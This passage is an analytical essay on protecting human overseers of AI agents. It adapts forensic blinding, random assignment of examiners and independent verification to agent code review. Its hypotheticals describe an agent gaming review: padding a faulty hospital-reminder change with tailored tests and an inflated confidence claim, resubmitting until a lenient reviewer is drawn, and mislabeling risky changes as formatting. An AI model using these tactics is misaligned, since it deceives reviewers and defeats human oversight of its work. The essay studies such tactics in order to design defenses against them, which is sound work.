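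*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment on questions with right answers. AI persuaders won people over in 83% of trials, compared with 65% for human persuaders. The AI persuaders did no worse on the first trial, before they had any history with the person, and arguing for the truth gave them no statistically significant advantage. If a system can persuade a stranger 83% of the time, tailoring can add at most 17 points, but an overseer would still be vulnerable without it.

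As with the therapy chatbot, a small average effect can include a large effect on a few people. If only 5% of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had responded to personalisation, each would have had to move by 8.6 points to produce the average of 0.43. The models also used personal data whenever they had it, so the averages understate what a more selective system could gain.

Even a uniform shift of 0.43 points would matter a little, because overseers often have to turn their confidence into a yes or no. Suppose reviewers approve work when their confidence passes a threshold, and that confidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points. The shift would then change at most 0.7% of verdicts. That is negligible for a single review, but an agent that submitted 10,000 pieces of work could get up to 70 more approved.

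The participants were mostly paid volunteers with little at stake. A professional reviewer who expects to find faults may be harder to persuade, in which case the experiments overstate the danger. But most participants used the system only briefly, while a reviewer may work with the same agent for months. The models were also weaker than today's. The newest one that tried to use profiles to persuade real people was Gemini 3 Flash, which Wachowiak and colleagues chose partly for its speed. A stronger model might make better use of a profile, though it would probably also be more persuasive without one.

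Hiding an overseer's identity would keep her profile from the system. If the profile contains only background facts, this alone might achieve little, since Hackenburg and colleagues found only a small effect from tailoring. It would achieve more if it also kept the system from seeing a record of her past mistakes. The system could still learn about her during a conversation, as the model did when the client mentioned working in a lab.

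## Blinding in forensic science and in AI oversight

Forensic laboratories also protect judgement by hiding information, such as a confession or a criminal record, from the examiner. Protection against tailoring instead hides information about the overseer from the AI system whose work she judges. The forensic experiments provide a good deal of evidence about blinding examiners but very little about blinding AI systems to their overseers.

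### How context changes an examiner's verdict

An examiner shows *contextual bias* when irrelevant facts about a case change how she interprets the evidence. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, notes that over 40% of formal requests for fingerprint examination include the suspect's criminal record, which has no bearing on whether the prints match. Some analysts know much more about the case. Thompson (2011), in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, quotes the laboratory notes of a DNA analyst in Virginia, who wrote of a suspect, "Need this case to put S. away".

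In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tested five working fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. The examiners had agreed to be tested within the following year, without knowing when. For each examiner, the researchers found an archived pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing of the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

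A colleague then handed each examiner the old pair and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid train bombing case. The examiners were told to ignore this story and judge only the prints. One examiner again found a match, three now said the prints definitely did not match, and one could not decide.

No examiner re-judged the prints without hearing the story, so some of the changed verdicts could be ordinary inconsistency. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which fingerprint experts who saw the same prints twice contradicted themselves about 10% of the time. At that rate, four or more examiners out of five would change their verdicts in only about one in 2,000 such experiments, so inconsistency alone is a poor explanation. However, the story was unusually strong, because an examiner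 who believed it had good reason to think that the prints came from different people.

Itiel Dror and David Charlton used more ordinary case information in a second experiment, also published in 2006. Six examiners each re-judged eight pairs of fingerprints from their own past cases. Four pairs came with no information about the case, and four came with information that suggested the examiner's earlier verdict was wrong, such as a confession or proof that the suspect had been in custody at the time of the crime.

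| What the examiner learned | Earlier verdict | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| A fact suggesting innocence | Match | 4 of 12 |
| A fact suggesting guilt | No match | 0 of 12 |
| Nothing | Match | 1 of 12 |
| Nothing | No match | 1 of 12 |

Researchers often quote a figure of 17% from this experiment, which comes from examiners changing their verdicts on 4 of the 24 pairs with a story. Examiners also changed their verdicts on 2 of the 24 pairs without one, and a difference of two verdicts could easily be chance. Learning a fact such as a confession never led an examiner to change an exclusion to a match, the error that would help to convict an innocent person. Five of the six changes involved pairs that independent experts had rated as difficult.

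Later research strengthens the case for contextual bias. In 2019, Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, reviewed 29 studies from 14 forensic disciplines. One of the studies, described in a post for CSAFE, an American centre for forensic statistics, tested whether the clothes found with a skeleton affect an anthropologist's view of its sex. Among the studies of practitioners and trainees, information about the suspect or the crime influenced conclusions in 9 of 11, and knowledge of an earlier verdict did so in all 4 that examined it. These counts show that the effect is common but do not measure its size, and experiments that find no effect may be less likely to be published.

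The way a laboratory presents a comparison can also lead examiners to expect a match. In 1987, Larry Miller asked 14 examiners to compare hairs from a crime scene with hairs from suspects. None of the suspects' hairs matched. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 30.4% of their answers when they had one suspect's hair, but in only 3.8% when they had hairs from five suspects.

### Examining the evidence first

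A laboratory can withhold a confession, but it can't withhold the suspect's fingerprint from the person who has to compare it. If she studies that print first, she may then "find" its features in a smudge from the crime scene. Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed a way to prevent this in DNA work, where the evidence is often a mixture from several people. As Thompson describes it, the analyst works in a fixed order:

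1. She examines the DNA from the crime scene and records every genetic profile that its contributors might have.
2. She learns the profiles of people whose DNA she would expect to find, such as the victim of a sexual assault and the victim's husband.
3. She looks at the crime-scene DNA again and records the possible profiles of anyone else who contributed.
4. Only then does she see the suspect's profile and compare it with what she has written down.

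The original proposal let the analyst revise her first reading freely after seeing the suspect's profile, as long as she documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, objected that documenting a biased change makes it more visible but does not prevent it. Their version, *linear sequential unmasking*, limits the changes. For instance, a laboratory might cap the number of changes, or let the analyst add features to her first reading but not delete any.

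Another option is to have her record her confidence in each part of that reading, perhaps by marking features green, yellow or red. She may later revise a feature she was unsure of, but if she wants to change one she had called certain, a second examiner reviews the change blind or the laboratory forbids it. The markings also show when a print has many doubtful features. The suspect's print could easily sway her in such a case, so the laboratory can bring in more examiners before anyone sees the suspect's print.

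Dror and Jeff Kukucka published an expanded version in 2021 that also covers work involving no comparison, such as autopsies and crime-scene investigation. It orders information by its power to bias, its objectivity and its relevance. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that a pathologist would begin with the body because it is objective, relevant and unlikely to bias her. Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned the criteria into a worksheet, on which 5 is the worst rating. They suggest rating another examiner's verdict on the same evidence 4 for biasing power, 3 for subjectivity and 5 for irrelevance, so it should come late or not at all.

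Their worksheet also deals with information from machines. A search of a fingerprint database returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity, and examiners may favour those near the top. Quigley-McBride et al. suggest that a colleague run the search and shuffle the list. The examiner compares the candidates in random order and records her conclusion before she sees the ranking. If the ranking changes her mind, she has to justify the change in writing.

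Showing examiners the physical evidence before the context does not always help. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* reports an experiment in which participants decided the manner of death, such as suicide or homicide, in cases of a single gunshot wound. Those who saw the autopsy findings first changed their conclusions to fit the circumstances of the death once they learned them. The autopsy contributed relatively little to the answer in these cases, so participants' conclusions followed the context whether they learned it first or last. The circumstances were also relevant to the manner of death, unlike a confession in a fingerprint case, so some of the changes may have been reasonable.

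### What examiners lose by not knowing

The most practical objection to blinding is that an examiner who knows too little may answer the wrong question. Keith Inman and Norah Rudin described laboratories that ran useless and even harmful tests because analysts had misunderstood the case. They once argued that forensic scientists should know as much about a case as possible, but both later supported blinding in some circumstances and helped write the 2008 proposal.

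Thompson recommends dividing the work between two people. A *case manager* talks to the detectives, helps decide what to collect and test, and knows the whole case. The analyst does the tests and receives only the facts she needs. She might learn that a fingerprint came from a curved glass surface, which affects how it looks, but not that the suspect has confessed. She writes her report, and the case manager explains it to the investigators.

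Many examiners doubt that they need such help. *Cognitive Bias and Blindness* (Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 403 forensic examiners in 21 countries, who on the whole regarded their own judgements as nearly infallible. Thompson reports that forensic scientists often tell him that a person of integrity can simply ignore irrelevant facts. But people are bad at noticing what influences them. In one experiment he describes, shoppers compared four pairs of socks and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. They denied that the position had mattered and said they had chosen on quality.

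A subtler objection is that context can make an examiner more accurate. Most people who confess are guilty, so an examiner who leans towards a match after a confession may be right more often. But if the confession has influenced her report, jurors who also hear the confession count it twice, a difficulty Thompson calls the criminalist's paradox. Suppose the odds of guilt are 1 to 10 before the court hears either piece of evidence. The confession multiplies them by 5, and the fingerprint, judged by itself, multiplies them by 20. If the two are independent, the odds become 10 to 1. If the examiner instead lets the confession strengthen her report, so that the fingerprint appears to multiply the odds by 100, the jurors arrive at 50 to 1. Dror makes the same point about a DNA expert who knows that a witness has identified the suspect.

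Laboratories have published little about how these methods work in practice. In 2011, Thompson knew of few laboratories that had adopted them. By 2022, according to Quigley-McBride and colleagues, a growing number used linear sequential unmasking, but relatively few first-hand accounts had been published. *Science serving justice* reports that Camilleri and colleagues developed and introduced a tool for managing bias, whose measures include removing irrelevant case information.

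*Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases* (2025) gives another example, from psychiatry. California's Department of State Hospitals has evaluators assess whether certain offenders with mental disorders need to be committed after prison. The department hides the prison system's opinions from the evaluators and does not tell them when a case is high-profile. The article warns that some files span decades of treatment, so finding the least biasing order in which to read the records may be impossible.

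None of these accounts reports a fall in wrong verdicts, which would be hard to measure because in real cases nobody knows for certain who left the print. Krane, Ford and colleagues (2009), in *Authors' Response*, agreed with their critics that more research was needed on how context affects DNA interpretation, but thought it foolish to assume in the meantime that there was no problem. *A risk-based approach to cognitive bias in forensic science* (2019) argues that laboratories should weigh costly measures against the risk they reduce, as with any business risk. The evidence that context sways examiners is considerably stronger than the evidence that blinding has made casework more accurate.

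### Hiding the context and hiding the overseer

In AI oversight, *context blinding* means keeping certain information from the overseer, at least until she has formed her own view. *Overseer anonymity* means keeping information about the overseer from the system.

| | Context blinding | Overseer anonymity |
|---|---|---|
| Who lacks the information | The overseer | The AI system |
| What is hidden | The system's stated confidence, its argument for its work | The overseer's name, past conversations, written comments |
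| Main target | Biases that most overseers share | Exploitation of one overseer's bias |
| What remains | Work tailored to her | Flaws that every overseer rewards |

The third row follows from the difference between shared and individual biases. A confession or a machine's stated certainty pushes most examiners in the same direction, so hiding either mainly reduces a shared bias. Tailoring depends on differences between overseers, which context blinding does not change.

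Evidence on face recognition suggests that a system's confidence is worth hiding. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports an experiment in which people compared a perpetrator's face with possible matches and saw similarity scores that supposedly came from the software. The researchers had assigned the scores at random, but participants judged a face to be more like the perpetrator's when its score was high. In that task, 74% of them identified one of the candidates as the perpetrator, although all the candidates were innocent. Similarly, the committees in Shi and colleagues' data did worse on the model's mistakes when they could see its answers.

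A review procedure could follow the forensic order almost unchanged. The overseer would read the task and the work, record her verdict and her confidence in it, and only then see the system's arguments for the work. Where the quality of the work later became known, a developer could check whether those arguments had corrected overseers' first verdicts or made them worse. A manager could also treat the overseer's first verdict and the system's stated confidence as separate evidence, because neither would have influenced the other.

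Context blinding is harder to apply to an AI system than to a police file, because the system writes both the evidence and the argument. If overseers see the argument late, a system rewarded in training for their approval can win more of it by moving its persuasion into whatever they see first. In software, this could mean reassuring comments in the code or a function with "verified" in its name. A similar problem arises in forensic science without anyone intending it. Dror and colleagues point out in their 2015 proposal that the meaning of the words in a handwriting sample can bias the examiner, who can hardly avoid reading them. A developer could strip the comments from code and replace the names, but the code's structure would have to stay.

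The gunshot experiment suggests a second limit of context blinding. When overseers can't tell much from the work alone about whether it is correct, their first view will be weak, and the system's argument may determine their final judgment however late they see it. Context blinding would then help least with work that people can't check, which is the work scalable oversight is meant for.

The forensic experiments offer no such guidance on overseer anonymity, because none of them involved evidence that could react to the examiner. To keep an overseer anonymous, a developer would have to remove her name and account details from everything the system reads, give the system no memory of earlier dealings with her, and withhold or alter her written comments before they reach it. Most paid raters already have much of this protection during training, but people who review an agent's finished work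 generally don't.

Removing only background facts about the overseer may achieve little, given the small effect Hackenburg and colleagues found. A system without any profile could still learn about her during a conversation, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did with its users.

### One review under both protections

Suppose an AI agent maintains a hospital's appointment-reminder software, and any of six programmers may review its changes. One of them, Maya, trusts long lists of passing tests too much. The agent has seen a year of her comments and has learned to supply such lists.

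The agent now proposes a faulty change. If a clinic moves an appointment, the patient still receives a reminder of the old time. Because Maya will review the change, the agent adds forty tests, none of which covers a moved appointment. It also attaches a message that gives its confidence as 97%. Maya reads the message, sees that all forty tests pass and approves the change.

With context blinding, a case manager, who could be a colleague or a simple program, stands between them. Maya first receives the code and a description of what the change should do. She writes down what might go wrong, her verdict, and how sure she is. She then sees the tests, and finally the message, and records any change of mind at each step.

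If Maya noticed at the start that moved appointments would fail, and marked this as certain, the procedure requires a colleague to look at the point before she can drop it, even if forty tests have passed. If she did not notice, the tests will reassure her as much as before, because the agent wrote them for her and reading them in a different order does not change that.

With anonymity instead, Maya reads everything at once, but the agent has no information about which of the six will review its work and no record of her comments. The forty tests would impress her but might irritate the other five, who would have to read them. If most of the others would notice the fault, the agent does better by fixing it. Maya then receives sound work, even though tests still impress her just as easily. But if all six would overlook moved appointments, the agent gains nothing by fixing the fault, and the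 claim of 97% confidence can still sway whoever reads it.

The case manager can do both jobs by filtering what passes between Maya and the agent. Maya then forms her first view without seeing the agent's claims, and the agent prepares its work without knowing her habits. The team will still miss any fault that none of them would look for.

### The costs of anonymity

Hiding Maya from the agent makes it hard for her to ask it anything. A question about why the code handles cancelled appointments separately might clear up a misunderstanding in a minute. Without such an exchange, a misunderstanding can go uncorrected, as in Irving and Askell's debate, where the honest side never learned that the judge had misread the question. The case manager could pass on Maya's questions in neutral wording, but this would be slower, and a reviewer who always asks about tests would still be recognizable. The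 team could instead agree on a standard list of questions for every change, though some would not fit.

The agent also loses information it could use to be helpful. A reviewer who does not know the clinic's booking rules needs a fuller explanation than one who wrote them. The case manager could tell the agent what kind of reader to expect, but every such detail makes the reviewer easier to identify. If only two of the six programmers are new to the booking rules, telling the agent that the reviewer is new to them raises its chance of guessing who she is from one in six to one in two. In the earlier example with three overseers, tailoring became worthwhile for the agent once that chance rose above one half.

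Feedback also becomes less informative. The comment "too clever, write it the boring way" might reach the agent as "rejected: hard to maintain", which is less likely to reveal who wrote it but less useful for the next draft. Less is lost when a comment concerns a fact about the work. From "Reminders go out with the old time when an appointment moves", the agent can learn exactly what to fix and little about Maya's tastes. A case manager could therefore pass on factual faults in full and reduce preferences to a few fixed categories.

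Even a bare verdict carries some information about the person who gave it. Suppose one of two reviewers approves 80% of an agent's changes, the other approves 40%, and either is equally likely to be assigned to it. If the agent knows that the same person has judged three of its changes and approved them all, the probability that it is dealing with the lenient reviewer is

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.4³) = 0.512 / 0.576 ≈ 89%.

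This assumes that the changes were of similar quality and that the agent knows both approval rates. A label like "Reviewer 4" therefore gives Maya little protection if she keeps it across reviews. The case manager would have to drop such labels and might also hold verdicts until several reviewers' can be sent together. Comments reveal more about a reviewer than verdicts do, because rewriting them only partly disguises her style and leaves her characteristic requests in place.

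These drawbacks are small when a reviewer only has to accept or reject finished work. They are much larger for someone who works with an agent every day, correcting its drafts and discussing its plans, because she can hardly do that job anonymously. Forensic laboratories have a similar difficulty with staff who collect evidence at a crime scene and can't avoid learning about the case. Dror proposes that someone else compare the fingerprints afterwards. A team could divide its work in the same way, so that one programmer talks freely to the agent and another, about whom the agent knows nothing, decides whether to accept the result.

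## Assigning overseers at random

If the same programmer always makes the final decision, an agent can learn from her verdicts what she accepts, even if nobody tells it her name. A fixed rota is little better, because the agent may work out whose turn it is. *Random assignment* means choosing the overseer by lot, so even an agent that knows everyone in the pool can't predict who will judge its work.

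Random assignment can stop a party from choosing its own examiner, as a lawyer does by hiring a psychologist with convenient views. It can also stop a producer from preparing for a known examiner, as the pupil did by adding anecdotes for Ben. Most of the evidence from courts and regulators concerns choosing an examiner, whereas tailoring by an AI system mostly involves preparing for one. An AI agent could also choose its examiner if a software project let it request a particular reviewer.

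### When each side hires its own expert

American lawyers look for psychologists and psychiatrists who are likely to support their side, as the Association for Psychological Science explains in *Predicting Sexual Crime*. So if the prosecution's expert rates an offender as more dangerous than the defence's expert does, the lawyers may have picked experts who already disagreed, or working for one side may have changed the experts' judgement.

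Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues separated these explanations in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders on two standard measures of risk, and randomly assigned each expert to believe they were working for the prosecution or the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average prosecution expert in that comparison scored the offender higher than about 80% of the defence experts.

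Lawyers could not choose the experts, who were assigned at random, yet the experts' scores still favoured the side they thought had hired them. Random assignment is therefore not enough to prevent this bias if the expert knows who is paying.

A lawyer's choice of expert could add a bias of similar size. Suppose experts' scores for an offender follow a bell curve, and a lawyer consults three experts but uses only the most favourable score. On average, that score will be 0.85 standard deviations more favourable than the score of one expert chosen at random. With ten experts, the advantage is about 1.5 standard deviations.

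In real cases, both effects can occur together. *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice* (Wong, Aharoni and colleagues, 2015), a report for the US National Institute of Justice, describes a study of chest X-rays from people claiming exposure to asbestos. Doctors hired by the claimants found signs of exposure far more often than radiologists who didn't know who had requested the reading.

### Blind experts from a roster

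In 2010, the legal scholar Christopher Robertson proposed a procedure to deal with both problems. As Wong and colleagues describe it, a lawyer who wants an expert opinion asks an intermediary, such as a scientific association. The intermediary draws an expert from its roster and passes on the question without revealing which side is asking. The expert learns this only after giving the opinion. The lawyer can then use the opinion in court if it is favourable or keep it private if it isn't.

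Lawyers might volunteer to use blinded experts because jurors find them more convincing. In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* (2012), Robertson and Yokum showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged medical malpractice trial. Either side was more likely to win when its expert had worked blind. The study doesn't show that blinded experts are right more often.

The weak point is that a lawyer can hide an unfavourable opinion and ask for another randomly chosen expert. Jonah Gelbach, another legal scholar, calls this "expert mining". He considered making litigants disclose how many experts they had consulted, or excluding every opinion after the first. Robertson's reply, *The problem of biased experts, and blinding as a solution*, defends a rule that requires disclosure only under certain conditions.

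Wong and colleagues tested whether blinding makes experts more accurate. They gave 580 members of scientific societies, more than half of whom had served as expert witnesses, a problem about a theft in which face-recognition software placed the defendant in a stairwell. The participants had to judge how likely it was that the defendant had used the stairwell. They were told that about 10% of the people in the building had used it, and that the software correctly identifies 99% of those people but wrongly places 11% of the others there.

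The answer is 50%, because out of 1,000 people, the software flags 99 of the 100 who used the stairwell and 99 of the 900 who didn't. Among participants who answered without help, 88% got this wrong.

The researchers told some participants that they worked for the prosecution and others that they worked for the defence, and left the rest blind. Without help, the blind group's answers were off by an average of 33.6 percentage points, compared with 32.6 for the defence and 34.8 for the prosecution, so blinding gave no clear advantage. Learning that a panel of 12 scientists had unanimously answered 50% helped more, reducing the average error from 33.7 to 27.7 points among people who had already given an answer.

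An online puzzle puts less pressure on an expert than a paying client does, so blinding may matter more in real cases. The experiment didn't test drawing experts by lot, but it illustrates a limit of doing so. If 88% of a pool would get a question wrong, a fair draw will usually pick someone who gets it wrong.

### Sending evidence to laboratories by lot

The economist Roger Koppl proposes assigning forensic evidence to laboratories at random. In *Reducing Error Rates*, he describes an American system in which each jurisdiction has, roughly speaking, one laboratory, so random assignment would first require several competing laboratories in each jurisdiction. One draw would decide which laboratory examines each piece of evidence, and another would select some of the evidence for repeat tests at other laboratories. His article *Breaking Up the Forensics Monopoly*, in the magazine *Reason*,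 adds that examiners would not know when another laboratory was testing the same evidence.

Random assignment would also make the laboratories comparable. Each would receive a fair sample of the cases, so their overall results should be similar. Koppl suggests investigating any laboratory that reports unusually many inconclusive findings.

A developer could check overseers in the same way. Suppose Ben approves 90 out of 100 outputs, while each of his colleagues approves about 60. If the team assigns work by subject, Ben may just receive better outputs. But the gap is far too large to be chance if the team assigns work at random, so Ben must be more lenient. The developer can then re-examine some of the outputs to find out who is right.

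Koppl, Robert Kurzban and Lawrence Kobilinsky ran laboratory experiments that compared asking one person to identify the truth with asking several people independently. *Epistemics for Forensics* (2008) reports that using several people cut by two thirds the rate at which biased observers obscured the truth. Their conference paper *Don't Blame the Forensic Scientist!* explains that the gain came from having more than one examiner, as the individual examiners didn't become more accurate. The experiments therefore support Koppl's repeat tests, but they don't show what assigning cases at random adds.

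There is little sign that any forensic system has adopted these proposals. In 2015, Wong and colleagues wrote that it was still uncertain how Robertson's procedure could be implemented, and that nobody had yet examined it in criminal cases. The Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts* presents it as an option that lawyers in civil cases can already use. Random assignment has had a large trial, but in pollution control.

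### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Most of these factories hired and paid a private auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these audits were often fictional. Only 7% of the auditors' readings for one air pollutant were above the legal limit, compared with 59% when independent engineers took measurements at the same factories. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

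Audit prices also suggested that audits were not being done properly. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Gujarat already banned auditors from working for the same factory more than three years in a row and could withdraw the licences of those who filed false reports, but neither rule had solved the problem.

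The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a new system. They took 473 factories and assigned about half of them, by lot, to a system with four changes:

- A draw decided which auditor each factory had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
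- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The factories also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one.

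This can't be attributed to random assignment alone, because every factory in the new system got all the changes at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes also depend on each other. If nobody checks the readings, a randomly assigned auditor can still take a bribe. If there are checks but factories choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, an auditor has a reason to invent the readings, whether randomly assigned or not. To isolate the effect of random assignment, an experiment would need another group of factories that had the same fees and checks but chose their own auditors.

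The trial also provides little evidence about preparing for a known examiner. Auditors arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a factory could run its pollution controls properly for the day. Random assignment stopped factories from choosing their auditors, but they still knew who was coming and when. The trial is therefore more relevant to a company that hires its own outside evaluator for an AI system than to an AI agent that tailors its work to a reviewer.

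Gujarat's regulator kept the idea, approving random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and introducing them in 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the research. The research centre J-PAL explains in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor regulators can influence the choice. India's national audit rules of 2025 also use random selection, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*.

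### Drawing the overseer after the work is finished

Random assignment makes the choice of overseer unpredictable, but it doesn't hide who was chosen. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained didn't choose its users, but it still targeted the exploitable ones because it had access to cues about each user.

The draw should therefore come after the output is fixed:

1. The agent submits its work, and a program stores a copy that the agent can't change.
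2. The program draws an overseer.
3. The overseer judges the stored copy.
4. The agent receives the verdict.

If the overseer is drawn after the agent finishes its work, the agent can't use the overseer's name to tailor that work, even if the name leaks immediately after the draw. Drawing the overseer first is harder, because the team has to keep the name secret for as long as the agent is working, perhaps for days, and the agent may be able to read the team's calendar and messages.

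The agent must also be unable to predict the draw, so it shouldn't have access to the program that makes it. The draw should be reasonably even, too. Suppose Maya, who reviews the hospital's reminder software, is usually free and does 60% of the reviews. An agent that always guesses Maya will be right 60% of the time, often enough to make tailoring worthwhile in the example with three overseers. An even draw among the six programmers would reduce that chance to about 17%.

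Even if the overseer is drawn at the ideal time, the agent can still tailor its output to the majority of the pool, as the prosecutor did when 80% of the judges were lenient.

Some kinds of oversight have no finished output to lock before the overseer is drawn. In a consultancy, or a debate where the judge can ask questions, the system writes most of its answers after it has started learning about the judge. Debaters could fix their opening arguments before the draw, but not their replies. A similar problem arises when a reviewer sends work back with comments. The team could give the next draft to someone else, but then the agent gets another chance with a new overseer.

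### Submitting until someone approves

Koppl (2012) warns in *Leveraging Bias in Forensic Science* that many reforms work only until the people affected learn to evade them. The easiest way to evade random assignment is to ask for another draw.

Suppose a faulty output would fool 5% of overseers. The agent can resubmit it as often as it likes, each attempt goes to a new overseer from a large pool, and one approval is enough. The probability that at least one of *n* overseers approves it is

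1 − 0.95ⁿ

If 5% of a large pool of overseers would be fooled, the chance that random assignment reaches at least one of them is 5% after one attempt, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty. In a pool of twenty with one such overseer, ten attempts with different people have a 50% chance of reaching her, and twenty are certain to.

Resubmission also makes tailoring worthwhile again. An agent that knows Maya's weakness for long lists of tests can write for her and resubmit until she is drawn. With six reviewers and a fresh draw each time, it has about a two-in-three chance of reaching her within six attempts. It doesn't need to know who is reviewing, because it only needs the approval.

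The draw therefore has to be binding. In Gujarat, a factory couldn't dismiss its assigned auditor in the hope of a better report. But a strict limit of one attempt would be unfair to good work that happened to meet the wrong overseer. If each overseer wrongly rejects sound work 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the choice looks like this:

| Attempts allowed | Faulty output gets approved | Sound output never gets approved |
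|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | Almost never |
| 20 | 64% | Almost never |

A second attempt rescues most of the sound work, and further attempts mainly help faulty work. In practice, a second attempt would rescue somewhat less than the table shows, because overseers' mistakes won't be fully independent. An explanation that confuses one reader may confuse the next.

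The team could also keep the earlier verdicts instead of letting a new approval replace them. One approval after nine rejections is weak evidence that the work is good. The new overseer shouldn't see those rejections, since they could sway her, but a case manager could keep count and make the final decision.

Whatever the limit, the team has to decide what counts as another attempt. An agent should get a new review after fixing a real fault, but not after only renaming a few variables. It is safer to count attempts at a task than submissions of a particular text, and to count all copies of the agent together, since ten copies could otherwise each make a "first" attempt.

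### Keeping specialist knowledge

Choosing overseers at random from the whole team can waste expertise, because a change to encryption code might go to someone who designs web pages. Suppose the team's encryption specialist would catch 90% of the faults in such code, or 75% if the agent tailored its work to her, while a randomly chosen colleague would catch only 50%. The team should then assign the code to the specialist, even if the agent knows she will review it. Random assignment is worthwhile only if making tailoring harder prevents more mistakes than using less skilled overseers causes. Since personalisation added so little in the largest persuasion study, a team shouldn't give up much skill to make assignment random.

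The usual answer is to draw lots only among qualified people. Robertson's intermediary would use a roster of qualified experts. In Gujarat, the draw included only certified auditors, and audit firms received factories in proportion to their number of certified teams. If the software team had three encryption specialists, it could draw one of them and still expect to catch close to 90% of the faults. An agent that had to guess which specialist would review its code would be right only a third of the time.

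Random assignment works less well if the three specialists all trained in the same way and overlook the same things, because the agent can then tailor its output to all three at once. If the team has only one specialist, random assignment is impossible.

The team also has to decide who is qualified, and credentials may be a poor guide. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, people with advanced science degrees did no better on the stairwell problem than people without them. Those who had served as expert witnesses did worse, by almost 6 points on average. This was only one probability puzzle, but it suggests choosing the pool by how well people have judged similar work.

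Even when reviewers are drawn at random from a pool, an agent can influence who reviews its work if it can affect which pool the work goes to. For example, if formatting changes go to the least careful reviewers, an agent could get a risky change to them by labeling it "formatting". Whoever sorts the work should look at the change itself and ignore the agent's description of it.

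## Independent verification by a second overseer

Even a randomly drawn reviewer can miss a fault, so a team may want a second opinion. *Independent verification* means that a second person judges the same work without knowing the first person's verdict. Forensic laboratories often use a weaker check, in which the second examiner knows the first one's conclusion. That check failed in the 2004 Madrid bombing case, which Dror and his colleagues later used to mislead the examiners in their experiment.

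### The Mayfield error

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) describes how the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to a lawyer in Oregon. Spanish police found the print on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. A database search produced a similar print from Mayfield, and an FBI examiner declared a match. A second examiner verified it, and the head of the unit agreed. In April the Spanish police reported that they doubted the match, but the FBI's laboratory stood by it. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May, and a court-appointed expert also concluded that the print was his. The Spanish police then traced it to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and the FBI released Mayfield after two weeks in custody.

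The review's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* explains how four experienced people agreed on a false match. As many as ten features of Mayfield's print resembled Daoud's. A search through tens of millions of prints is likely to find such look-alikes, because it returns the most similar prints. The first examiner also marked five matching features that don't exist on Daoud's finger. He had apparently read them into a blurred print after seeing Mayfield's, the mistake that sequential unmasking is meant to prevent.

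It is less clear whether knowing the first verdict misled the others. A panel of experts convened by the FBI thought it had "tainted" the later examinations, but the Inspector General didn't find enough evidence for this. The verifier was a retired examiner working on contract, who didn't depend on his colleague for promotion and had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding. However, he declined to be interviewed and had left no notes. The head of the unit admitted that respect for his two colleagues had biased him, although he had only reviewed their results, not formally verified them.

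The Inspector General gave weight to the court's expert, who had no FBI colleagues to pressure him. The expert's mistake suggests that such pressure wasn't necessary for the error. But he wasn't a blind verifier. He later said that his mind had "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification", so he knew the FBI's verdict when he examined the print.

Another concern was that the unit's head, who had taken over in 2001, had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. The first examiners may have been very careful, or the verifiers may have caught few of their mistakes.

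### What the FBI changed

Before the error, FBI examiners could choose their own verifiers. If a verifier declined to confirm a match, a supervisor could pick another verifier without recording the refusal, much as an AI agent might resubmit its work until someone approves it. The Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) found that supervisors had begun choosing the verifiers, who had to document their own examinations.

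Ordinary verifiers still knew the first examiner's verdict, but when a conclusion concerned only one print, another examiner also had to check it blind. This examiner came from a different team and received a photograph with no markings and no sign that a database search had suggested the match. Blind verifiers also received prints that the first examiner had excluded or found inconclusive, so they couldn't assume every case was a match. Those the Inspector General interviewed said they couldn't guess the first verdict.

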